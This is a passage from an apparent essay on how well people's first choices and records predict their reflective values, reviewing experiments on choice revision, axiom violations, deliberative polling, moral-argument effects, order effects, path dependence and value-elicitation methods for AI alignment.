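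To find out what the revisions had removed, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has a level of risk aversion, x, and makes a new random error, ε, in every choice. She picks the safer plan if:

x + ε ≥ κ

Here κ is the level of risk aversion at which someone would be indifferent between the two plans. By the end of the second session, the variance of the errors was about 70% lower than at the start, so a typical error was a little over half its original size. The model gave no evidence of a systematic change in the students' average risk aversion, although that estimate is noisy.

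If the model is right, first choices are like readings from bathroom scales that are sometimes a kilo too high and sometimes a kilo too low. Let d be the distance between a student's actual risk aversion and κ, and let σ be the standard deviation of her errors. The probability that her first choice agrees with the one she would make without error is:

P(agree) = Φ(d/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d equals σ, the probability is 0.84, and it rises to 0.97 if her errors shrink to 55% of their original size. If d is only a fifth of σ, the same reduction raises the probability only from 0.58 to 0.64. First choices are therefore good evidence when a student clearly prefers one plan, and weak evidence when she is nearly indifferent, which is also when a mistake matters least to her. Several first choices are better evidence than one. If each of three has a 0.84 probability of agreeing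 with her considered preference, and the errors are independent, the majority has a 0.93 probability of agreeing with it.

This works only if the errors aren't mostly in the same direction, so it matters that average risk aversion seems not to have changed. But an average can hide opposite biases in different people, and under the model, students' real preferences fit the standard theory, so every departure from it counts as error. In the raw data, students did move slightly towards riskier plans. The model's explanation is that most of them had preferred the riskier plans all along, and random errors had made them look more cautious than they were. Benjamin and colleagues warn that this explanation depends on the model being correct.

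Ana's first choices may also contain more than random error. Choosing an imaginary pension doesn't require resisting temptation.

### Did the students correct a choice or change what they wanted?

Some students also answered a question on the computer about why they had revised a choice. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38.4% they said all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as signs that the students had come to understand their preferences better, and a defender of the discovery view would agree. But someone who holds the making view could take the second answer literally. In those cases, the first choice may have been good evidence of what the student wanted when she made it.

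A student could also make her answers more consistent with each other without getting any closer to a stable preference. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by comparing the two sessions. First choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time, and final choices matched 72.2% of the time. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. The increase is too large to put down to chance, but it is small compared with the fall in inconsistency. When students faced the same sums, their final choices still differed between sessions more than a fifth of the time.

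People may also revise their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The 1.9% figure doesn't rule this out, since a student eager to look consistent would have left her consistent pairs alone. Benjamin and colleagues admit their wording may have given a hint. The screen told students they had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other plan in another, and the researchers now recommend "and" instead.

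One result is hard to explain as a wish to please. Some students made different choices for age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe plan, which standard theory treats as irrelevant. Of the relevant pairs of choices, 13.9% were inconsistent in this way at the start and 14.2% at the end. If the students had only wanted to look consistent, they would presumably have removed these inconsistencies too. Perhaps giving up a sure thing mattered to them, although Benjamin and colleagues tried one model of how it might and found that it didn't fit.

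### Rules that people want to follow

Asking people first what standards they want their choices to meet is a more direct way to find out whether a choice is a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, who chose between lotteries for real money. They presented six axioms, or rules of consistent choice, as patterns of coloured circles. *Transitivity*, for example, is the rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which Sen's polite guest breaks, is the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed.

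People could let each rule determine a choice for them or choose for themselves. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They also saw each rule's opposite, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. They accepted these opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

Participants then chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to break the rules. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not broke it 24% of the time. When people broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side. In 47% of these conflicts people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict as it was.

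Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by people's own standards. Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version where choosing without the rule cost $1, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. But in half of all conflicts, people kept their original lottery choices, even though the researchers had picked questions likely to produce violations.

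It's also unclear how much of the revision was reflection and how much deference to a rule on a screen. People who had accepted a reversed rule changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts, although the researchers had designed these rules to be unappealing. In a shorter online study, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 500 people about *independence*, the rule that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when each is mixed in the same way with a third. People changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with this rule and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people online were paying less attention. If so, many of these revisions are poor evidence of what people wanted.

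The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom more often than they gave up the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%). So siding with the axiom was not a sign of being more reflective.

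### Two challenges

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules. But they found evidence for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, that people regard breaking them as a mistake. The new experiment covered only independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the results for the other five rules rest on the original data.

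A lack of evidence that people regard a violation as a mistake doesn't show that they meant it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some rules are so complicated that people may not recognise a violation even when somebody points it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures fit this suggestion fairly well. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives and 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence.

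Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that many violations are intentional. They redesigned the experiment and tested 237 people at the University of Bonn on four rules each, which gave 948 cases. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changed her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up not wanting it. About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these groups, and nearly 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases, people hadn't broken the rule.

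Some of the lotteries gave people a reason to break a rule called *first-order stochastic dominance*. One lottery had a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing. Another had the same chance of €30, but a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing. The first looks better, and under the rule everyone should choose it. But a single random number decided what both lotteries would pay. There was a 20% chance that the first would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30, so someone who hates regret might reasonably choose the second.

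Herweg and colleagues also changed whose choices counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. Someone who rejected a rule, broke it and saw nothing wrong with that would not appear in their results, although she is the clearest example of an intentional violator. When Herweg and colleagues left such people out of their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule:

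| Rule | People who wanted it at first | Clear violations that were intentional | The same, counting only people who wanted the rule at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency (treating lotteries with the same odds alike) | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence (ignoring a prize that both lotteries share) | 40% | 91% | 63% |

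Differences in who is counted therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, when people resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or giving up the rule, they gave up the rule about 22% of the time. The share of intentional violations in the last column is well above that for three of the four rules.

Other changes could account for the rest. Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed rules, which may have made the ordinary ones look more sensible by contrast. They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". They showed people all their choices relevant to a rule together, including those that followed it, so someone who had broken it repeatedly could see the pattern and decide that she had meant to. They also tried a display that hid how the lotteries' prizes were linked. Nobody broke the dominance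 rule with that display, and for the other three rules it made little difference to the share of intentional violations. They didn't test their other changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

This dispute matters less than it seems to when we ask how well first choices predict considered ones. A person who violates an axiom intentionally stands by her first choice, so that choice was a good guide, while a person who violates it by mistake made an error in her first choice that reflection removed. The dispute matters much more to an economist who wants to correct people's choices to fit the axioms, because if Herweg and colleagues are right, such corrections would often replace a choice that the person has thought about and kept.

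### Political opinions after a weekend of discussion

A *deliberative poll* measures something closer to what most people mean by values than choices between lotteries do. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then bring them together to read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, they survey them again. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues did this with more than 500 registered American voters, in an event called America in One Room. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

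Some opinions changed a great deal over the weekend. The share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. These were among the largest changes, so they are not typical.

Percentages like these show only the minimum share of people who changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If support among Republicans fell from 79% to 40%, at least 49% of the original supporters must have stopped agreeing. The correlation between Republicans' answers before and after, counted as for or against, can't have been higher than about 0.42.

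First answers can still be useful when people change them a lot. If people rate a policy from 0 to 10 and discussion lowers every rating by exactly three points, anyone who knows about that shift can predict the later ratings perfectly from the first ones. Predictions become less accurate when people's ratings change by different amounts for reasons that the first survey didn't record.

People can also change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. A Republican who learned how long legal applications take may care about the rule of law as much as before, but now think that a different policy serves it better. In that case, her first answer was a poor guide to which policy she would support on reflection, but it may still have been a good guide to her reasons. A pollster who had asked for her reasons as well as her opinion could have predicted her second answer better.

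### Moral judgements after argument

People seem to change their minds much less when they consider arguments about a moral dilemma. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then to evaluate reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decisions only slightly more often than people who saw only supporting ones. People's first decisions accounted for most of the variation in their final ones, and the reasons they read accounted for relatively little.

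That would make first answers excellent evidence of considered ones, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since participants also rated the arguments for their own side more favourably. If someone dismisses every objection because she has already made up her mind, her second answer will match her first but be no better considered. On the discovery view, such agreement might mean only that she has repeated an error. An idealizer who wants people to weigh arguments fairly would say that this experiment did not create the conditions that matter.

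Arguments sometimes have larger effects. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, had the option of watching a video, and met for 50 minutes. Later, 43% of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In a follow-up study with 730 students, agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. At most 83% of the students could have given the same answer both times, and the correlation between the two answers could have been at most about 0.71. Both figures would be lower if any students had stopped agreeing.

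In the first study, the researchers also collected receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. As we would expect from premise 2, a receipt for a bean burrito doesn't record the argument that led to the purchase. But the researchers could still detect the effects of the class by comparing the two groups' receipts.

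The researchers could not tell which part of the class had caused the change. The students may have found the argument convincing, or they may have remembered what their classmates thought. The difference matters if reflection partly makes values what they are.

### Recording reflection as it happens

Some AI alignment researchers try to collect people's reflection directly instead of inferring its results from past behaviour. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews people about how a computer-controlled agent should behave. In their larger study, 21 people watched a figure gather apples on a farm divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and decided when the figure was behaving respectfully.

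Each participant began by commenting on varied examples. A language model then guessed which features she was relying on, suggested others to consider, and asked her to explain why each did or didn't matter. It also asked her about the example it was least sure how to classify. Finally, she judged 50 scenes, and the model tried to predict her judgements from the conversation. Nine other people did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Across the two studies, the predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

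So a record of someone's reflection helps to predict what she will say afterwards. But Blair and colleagues collected the 50 judgements only after the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversation had changed them. Suppose a participant had never thought about who owned the orchards until the language model suggested it, and then judged every scene by ownership. She may have noticed something she had cared about all along, or she may have adopted the suggestion because it sounded intelligent. In the second case, the system would be predicting the effect of its own suggestion.

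Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman want to record which changes people regard as improvements. In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord describes their "values cards", which list what a person pays attention to when she acts on a value. Two people may both value honesty, but one checks whether she can fully endorse what she is saying, while the other checks whether listeners might take her words to mean something stronger. The researchers then ask people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. When people broadly agree, the researchers draw an arrow from one value to the other, and these arrows form a *moral graph*.

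They tried this in 2023 with 500 Americans, using three divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction, so they don't show whether people would still endorse their cards a month later, or whether the values the arrows point to are wiser.

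The arrows could still be useful evidence about someone who has not taken part. Suppose many people used to call their parents out of duty, now call because they are curious about them, and think the change was for the better. If Ana calls her parents out of duty, an observer has some reason to expect that she would approve of the same change.

### Where observation ends

The first answers in these studies are close to ordinary observational data, but the later ones come after researchers have intervened to change how people think, by pointing out a conflict, presenting an argument or suggesting something to consider. A sceptic could therefore cite these studies as evidence that we have to make people reflect to find out what they would endorse, and that their ordinary records are useless.

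But researchers need to intervene with only some people to learn how to interpret other people's records. The observer of Ana's evenings had to invent his rates of 70% and 40%. Suppose a researcher collected phone logs from 300 people whose fathers live alone, spent an afternoon going through each person's log with them, and asked which evenings they stood by. The researcher could then count how often people with logs like Ana's stood by their video evenings. Anyone who had only a log could use those rates instead of invented ones.

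The people in the study would have to resemble Ana, but people who give up an afternoon to discuss their fathers may be more dutiful than she is. The researcher would also have to assume that what people say after the afternoon is closer to what they value than what they did before it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, and demand effects are one reason to question this one. But it is easier to examine than an assumption about a planner, because the researcher can change the wording, have someone else conduct the interview, or ask again by post.

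### From hours to years

The reflection in these studies lasted between a few minutes and a long weekend, but some of its effects lasted longer. Fishkin and colleagues found that the deliberators' voting still differed from the control group's about a year after America in One Room. Andrew Jalil and colleagues found that students who heard a 50-minute talk about meat, health and the climate bought less meat for three years.

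Other effects faded quickly. In the first session at Cornell, the average number of circular patterns in a student's choices fell from 1.1 to 0.1. When the students returned a few weeks later and made new choices, the average was back up to 0.8. They had probably learned something about avoiding such errors, but most of the improvement had gone. If this is typical, records of people's choices will still contain many of the old mistakes even after those people have reflected carefully.

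We also can't infer the effect of years of thought from the lasting effect of one conversation. Suppose people's answers before and after an afternoon's reflection correlate at 0.95. If reflection mostly removes random errors, later afternoons will change answers less and less, and first answers will remain a good guide however long people keep thinking. But if each afternoon moves people in a new direction, with the same correlation of 0.95 at each step, their first answers will correlate at only about 0.36 with their answers after twenty afternoons. A study of one afternoon would give the same result in both cases. Benjamin and colleagues found that inconsistencies were still declining after eight rounds, so even in their simple setting they could not tell where the process would stop.

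Over years, people also choose what to think about, and their lives change as they think. Ana might reconsider her evenings because her father has a fall, she has a child, or a friend's father dies. Researchers can't reproduce these events in an afternoon experiment. To learn how well a log like hers predicts what people conclude after such events, they would have to collect logs now and ask the same people again in ten years.

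## When reflection has no single outcome

A study that followed people for ten years would record only one course of reflection for each person. It could not show what values the same person would have reached if she had met the same facts and arguments in a different order.

Suppose that before Ana decides how to spend her evenings, she will spend a weekend with her father and have a long talk with Marta, a friend who wore herself out looking after her own mother. If she visits her father first, she notices how quiet his flat is, and later takes Marta's story as advice about how to keep calling him without exhausting herself. She concludes that he comes first. If she talks to Marta first, she starts to protect her evenings and sleeps better. When she then visits her father, they have a good weekend, and she decides that one visit a month is worth more than many tired phone calls. She concludes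 that her rest comes first on weekdays. Either way, she learns the same facts, nobody deceives her, and she is glad afterwards that she did things in that order.

This is *path dependence*, where the outcome of reflection depends on the order or circumstances in which it happens. An observer who understood Ana's psychology perfectly would know that she could reach either conclusion. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that she will visit her father first, he should also think there is a 60% chance that she will conclude that her father comes first. Her phone log can't improve that estimate, because he already understands her psychology, but a train ticket could, because it is evidence of whom she will visit first.

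The figure of 0.6 makes sense because Ana will actually do one of these things first. On the idealizing view, the reflection that matters is hypothetical, so there may be no fact about how likely it is to go one way. The observer could instead count the reasonable courses, but the result depends on how he divides them. If he counts just the two orders, half favour her father. If he splits the visit-first course into a winter version and a summer version, two thirds do. He cannot tell from Ana's records which count to use.

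### Three reasons for being unsure

An observer who gives a probability of 0.6 may simply lack information. Perhaps every reasonable course of reflection would lead Ana to the same conclusion, and he hasn't worked out which. In that case, more varied data can move his probability towards 0 or 1 if he interprets them with sound assumptions.

If the outcome depends on the path, more data about her present psychology will leave him with two possible conclusions. He can still learn a lot from the data, such as what the two conclusions are and what would tip her towards each. He can then say that she will put her father first if she visits him before she talks to Marta. But if both paths are equally good, the idealizing view gives no single answer about which she values more, and he would mislead her father if he reported only the more likely conclusion. He should also be careful about helping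 her, because if he books her train for the weekend before she sees Marta, he may settle the matter without meaning to.

Or perhaps nothing settles it until Ana decides. *On the limits of idealized values* shows how this could happen even at the end of ideal reflection. Someone might believe that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, this means only that she should do whatever she does, so she can settle the question only by choosing. Data can show which choices Ana could live with, and may predict her choice very well, but they can't show that she has a value before she has formed it.

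### Which procedure counts?

Path dependence would matter less if one way of reflecting were clearly the right one. Carlsmith considers three ways to identify it and finds a serious problem with each.

We could choose a procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, because once Ana has it, she has nothing more to learn about the world. But a being that knew everything would hardly resemble her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. It would be similarly odd to work out what an ant values by asking what it would want if it were omniscient.

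Full information may also fail to resolve Ana's conflict. If she can't work out how to weigh rest against loyalty from everything she knows now, it isn't clear why learning the remaining facts would help. So the procedure needs further rules, such as how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with her intuitions about particular cases. Scientists prefer simple theories because simplicity helps them find the truth. We can't justify a rule for Ana in the same way if, as Enoch objected, idealizers leave no independent truth to find, so the choice of rules looks arbitrary.

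We could let Ana's actual attitudes choose the procedure. If she trusts long talks with her sister more than solitary thought, for example, the outcome of those talks determines what she values. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about her evenings. The proposal also puts her trust in the talks beyond criticism. If she learned that enough of them would make her drop her oldest friend, she might reasonably trust them less, but the proposal would require her to accept that outcome. Some people also trust procedures that shut out information, like the member of a sect who thinks it wise to read only what the sect publishes.

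We could instead use the procedure Ana would choose if she were idealized, but this is circular because we first have to say how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing can leave its victim grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either, because it's unclear why we should have ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a million.

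The most promising of these is to start from Ana's actual attitudes without treating any of them as final. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader suggests taking small steps and, after each one, deciding whether to approve the next. Ana might first get some sleep, then decide whom to talk to, and then decide how far to trust what she has heard. At each step she can criticise the procedure in light of everything else she cares about. The reader admits that even the simplest steps involve value judgements. Small steps may also make path dependence worse, since an early difference affects what Ana is like when she chooses all the later steps.

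But this approach gives data another use, as evidence about which ways of reflecting Ana trusts. Her messages may show whom she asks for advice when something matters to her, and which of her past decisions she now calls hasty.

### Knowing what different lives are like

Some philosophers doubt that one person could have the information that idealizers want to give her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices, such as that between a religious and a secular life, where what a person comes to value depends on which she chooses. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains why such choices are harder than choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating one flavour doesn't change your tastes, but someone who compares a life of sympathy for others with a life of resolute obtuseness has to appreciate both, and appreciating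 each takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could be both sorts of person might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

Norlin replies that Rosati does not prove that such an adviser is impossible, and that her argument doesn't affect theories that require only as much information as the person herself could take in. That is a good reply, but limiting the information may bring path dependence back. If Ana can absorb only so much, what she learns first may affect what she has room for later.

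Rosati also asks why anyone should care what her idealized self wants. A tactless woman who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the advice of an idealized self who feels her friends' discomfort. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to a related argument of Rosati's by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her idealized self's concern for her friends is less alien to her. She may express such ideals even when her behaviour doesn't yet reflect them.

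Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach "unworkable". He considers two ways an adviser might learn what very different lives are like. If she lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and then recovered all her memories, her verdicts on the lives might conflict. *Against utilitarianism*, an essay about his argument, replies that Sobel is wrong to demand an adviser who never errs, since agents who follow any moral system can make mistakes. This reply helps people who treat the adviser as a source of evidence, but not those who think her verdict makes a thing valuable, because if she gives two verdicts, no further fact could show which one is the error.

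Removing a person's limits may also remove the reasons she values things as she does. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana has to rank her father and her rest because she has only one free hour. If she had unlimited time and energy, she wouldn't have to rank them, so we might not learn much about the ranking from the attitudes she would have then.

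The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty about ordinary lives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some of these also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman may try to decide by imagining what it would be like, but she can't imagine it accurately beforehand. If she has a child, she may judge the result by preferences she gained from becoming a mother.

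Suppose Ana is wondering whether to ask her father to live with her. An observer could interview a hundred people who did this and find that 80 of them are glad they did. That is evidence of what Ana would say after a year of living with him. But it doesn't show whether she would then be a better judge than she is now, because living with her father may change her standards as well as inform her. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Ana may already have an attitude to that question, and if so, records of what she says and does now can contain evidence of it.

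### Does the order of thinking matter?

Experiments on moral judgement show that the order in which people consider cases can affect what they conclude, at least in the short term. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in other people. These results challenge the view, which some philosophers had hoped was true, that experts would be immune. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this view the expertise defence.

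Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the order effect in a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone flips a switch to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. 24% of respondents rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

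Because the order was random, at least 21% of respondents would have answered this question differently if they had seen the cases in the opposite order. The other 79% may have had a view that didn't depend on the order, although some of their answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Expertise made no detectable difference to the effect of order. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the pair of cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. Some of them saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger change may be due to chance. The researchers also told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effect of order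 was no smaller.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Their average rating of the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned the push seem to have judged the switch more harshly to be consistent. If so, a wish to be consistent can make a person's conclusions depend on where she starts, so we can't assume that an idealizer will remove path dependence by making people's attitudes coherent.

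The wording of a problem mattered even more. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Among the philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "die", and 32% did when equivalent options were described by how many would "be saved".

These experiments lasted minutes, and it is less clear that order affects people's more general beliefs. In the 2012 study, philosophers were more likely to accept that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect if they had seen the switch case first (62% against 46%). The effect had disappeared in the later study, where the figures were 59% and 62%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that too few of the later participants were in comparable conditions to test the original result properly. Still, people judged the principle after seeing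 both cases, so some effects of order may fade once people have seen all the material.

### When neither option is better

Ana may also have no ranking for reflection to reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a person may have no way of weighing some standards against each other. If Ana has no way of weighing loyalty against rest, her preferences are *incomplete*. But she has to do something each evening, so her log will look as if she can compare her options.

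Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a fully rational person in this position can appear to make random errors. In their model, she settles each forced choice by giving the two standards weights that add up to 1, and the weights vary a little from one choice to the next. Let L be how much better calling is by the standard of loyalty, and R how much better it is by the standard of rest, which is negative if calling is worse. If t is the average weight on loyalty and τ measures how much that weight varies, then approximately:

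P(call) = Φ( [tL + (1 − t)R] / [τ |L − R|] )

Suppose L is 1, R is −1, t is 0.4 and τ is 0.1. The fraction is −1, so Ana calls on about 16% of evenings. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that she prefers videos and sometimes makes a mistake. But she looks erratic only when her standards conflict. If her father could visit her, which would be both loyal and restful, she would choose that almost every time.

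The two explanations can make different predictions. If both L and R double, the fraction stays the same, so Ana still calls on 16% of evenings. If she were instead making random errors of a fixed size, she would call on about 2% after the doubling. An observer could therefore test the explanations by looking at evenings when both the call and the rest mattered more than usual, though he would need to measure how much they mattered.

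The model is a proof about an imagined chooser, not evidence that people choose this way. It also leaves some doubt about whether Ana's preferences are incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues describe t as the weight the chooser intends to use. If Ana intends to give loyalty a weight of 0.4, she has a ranking but applies it unreliably. If she has no such intention, 0.4 only summarises how her evenings turned out.

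Their practical advice is to let people say that they can't compare two options. That would improve many surveys, including those that developers use to train AI systems on human preferences. It could also change how we read the Cornell retirement study, where some students may have changed their answers because they had no preference between the plans. But Ana has to do something with her evening even if she can't compare her options, so this advice helps us interpret what she says more than what she does.

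### Measuring a value can change it

Asking someone a question can change her later behaviour. Steven Sherman (1980) had people phone residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and ask them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. When the charity later asked for volunteers, about 31% of them agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had not made a prediction. The question may have reminded them of something they already valued, or they may have wanted to live up to what they had said. Either way, a researcher who compared their predictions with their later behaviour would overestimate how well such predictions describe people who haven't been asked.

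Acting on the data can have a larger effect, because it is repeated every day. Suppose an assistant on Ana's phone suggests either a call or a video each evening, and she does whatever it suggests. The assistant keeps a count of her evenings spent on each, starting both counts at one, and chooses at random with probabilities proportional to the counts. After eight evenings of videos and two of calls, the counts are nine and three, so there is a 75% chance that it will suggest a video next.

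Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*. The share of video evenings eventually settles near one value, but before the first evening every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After Ana has spent eight of the first ten evenings on videos, the expected long-run share is 75%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. So her log predicts her later evenings fairly well, even though she had no leaning either way at the start. The company might think it had measured her taste accurately, when its suggestions had produced the pattern.

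Real people don't do everything their phones suggest, but if Ana grows fond of what she does often, a weaker version of this process could still change what she would endorse, as well as what she does. The company could test this by choosing some suggestions without regard to her history. If she follows those just as readily, the pattern in her log is not evidence of what she wanted at the start. Records from before she had the assistant would be better evidence, as would a comparison with similar people who never had one.

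On the discovery view, the assistant has contaminated the evidence or replaced one value with another. On the making view, Ana might think about her new habit, approve of it and so make it her own value. The company's later data would then be accurate, but the company couldn't use that accuracy to justify having changed her.

### What can survive disagreement

Carlsmith allows that different courses of reflection might converge if they went on long enough. Ana might eventually reach the same conclusion whether she saw her father or Marta first. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. The effect on philosophers' principles did not reappear, which is mildly encouraging, but the Cornell students' final choices matched between sessions only a little more often than their first choices had. Researchers could test convergence more directly by giving random groups the same material in different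 orders and measuring over months whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

Even if everyone converged, we might not trust the result. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce such bliss that people who try them regularly come to think it the highest good. If every thorough course of reflection included some time in a machine, they might all lead to that view. As with the novel that turns altruists into egoists, we could still ask whether people had discovered something or become addicted.

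It may also be a mistake to expect a precise answer. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* compares the value of a life to baldness. A good account of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Similarly, if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is a persuasive defence of the idealizing view, since Ana's preferences may be incomplete anyway.

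But how much vagueness we can tolerate depends on which questions it affects. It matters little if it's vague whether Ana values opera slightly more than ballet. If it's vague what she should do on ordinary weekday evenings, the vagueness covers much of her life, including the question the observer wanted to answer. A helper who has to arrange one of those evenings wouldn't be wrong to choose either option, but he would be wrong to claim that she really valued that option most.

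A stronger reply is that the courses of reflection can lead to different answers on some questions and the same answer on others. Carlsmith points out that political parties may disagree about which voting procedure to use and still unanimously reject one that would make them all lose horribly. Similarly, Ana may end up calling her father every weekday or visiting him once a month, but on either course she would want to know if he had a fall. Her guilt, her two calls and her message to her sister all help to rule out an outcome in which she wouldn't care.

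Agreement among most courses is less reliable than agreement among all of them. Suppose three reasonable courses would lead Ana to rank weekday calls, monthly visits and free evenings in these ways:

| Course | Ranked first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calls | Visits | Free evenings |
| B | Visits | Free evenings | Calls |
| C | Free evenings | Calls | Visits |

Ana ranks calls above visits after two of the three courses of reflection, visits above free evenings after two, and free evenings above calls after two. An observer who accepted each majority would give her a circular ranking like that of Carlsmith's traveller, although no course of reflection leads to one. So a majority can be informative about a single question, but the observer can't always combine several majorities into a description of what she values.

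He also has to decide which courses are reasonable. Carlsmith considers the idea that we should distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speaker who could persuade people of anything. This test would rule out some kinds of brainwashing, but people become attached to their families and home towns in much the same way. Ana would probably have loved a different father if she had grown up with him, and few people would count that against her love for her own father.

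The observer can at least check how much his conclusions depend on his list. He could add the talks with Ana's sister, or leave out every conversation that ended in tears, and see which conclusions change. If every list he can take seriously leads to the conclusion that Ana would want to hear about her father's fall, he doesn't need to know which list is right before he phones her.
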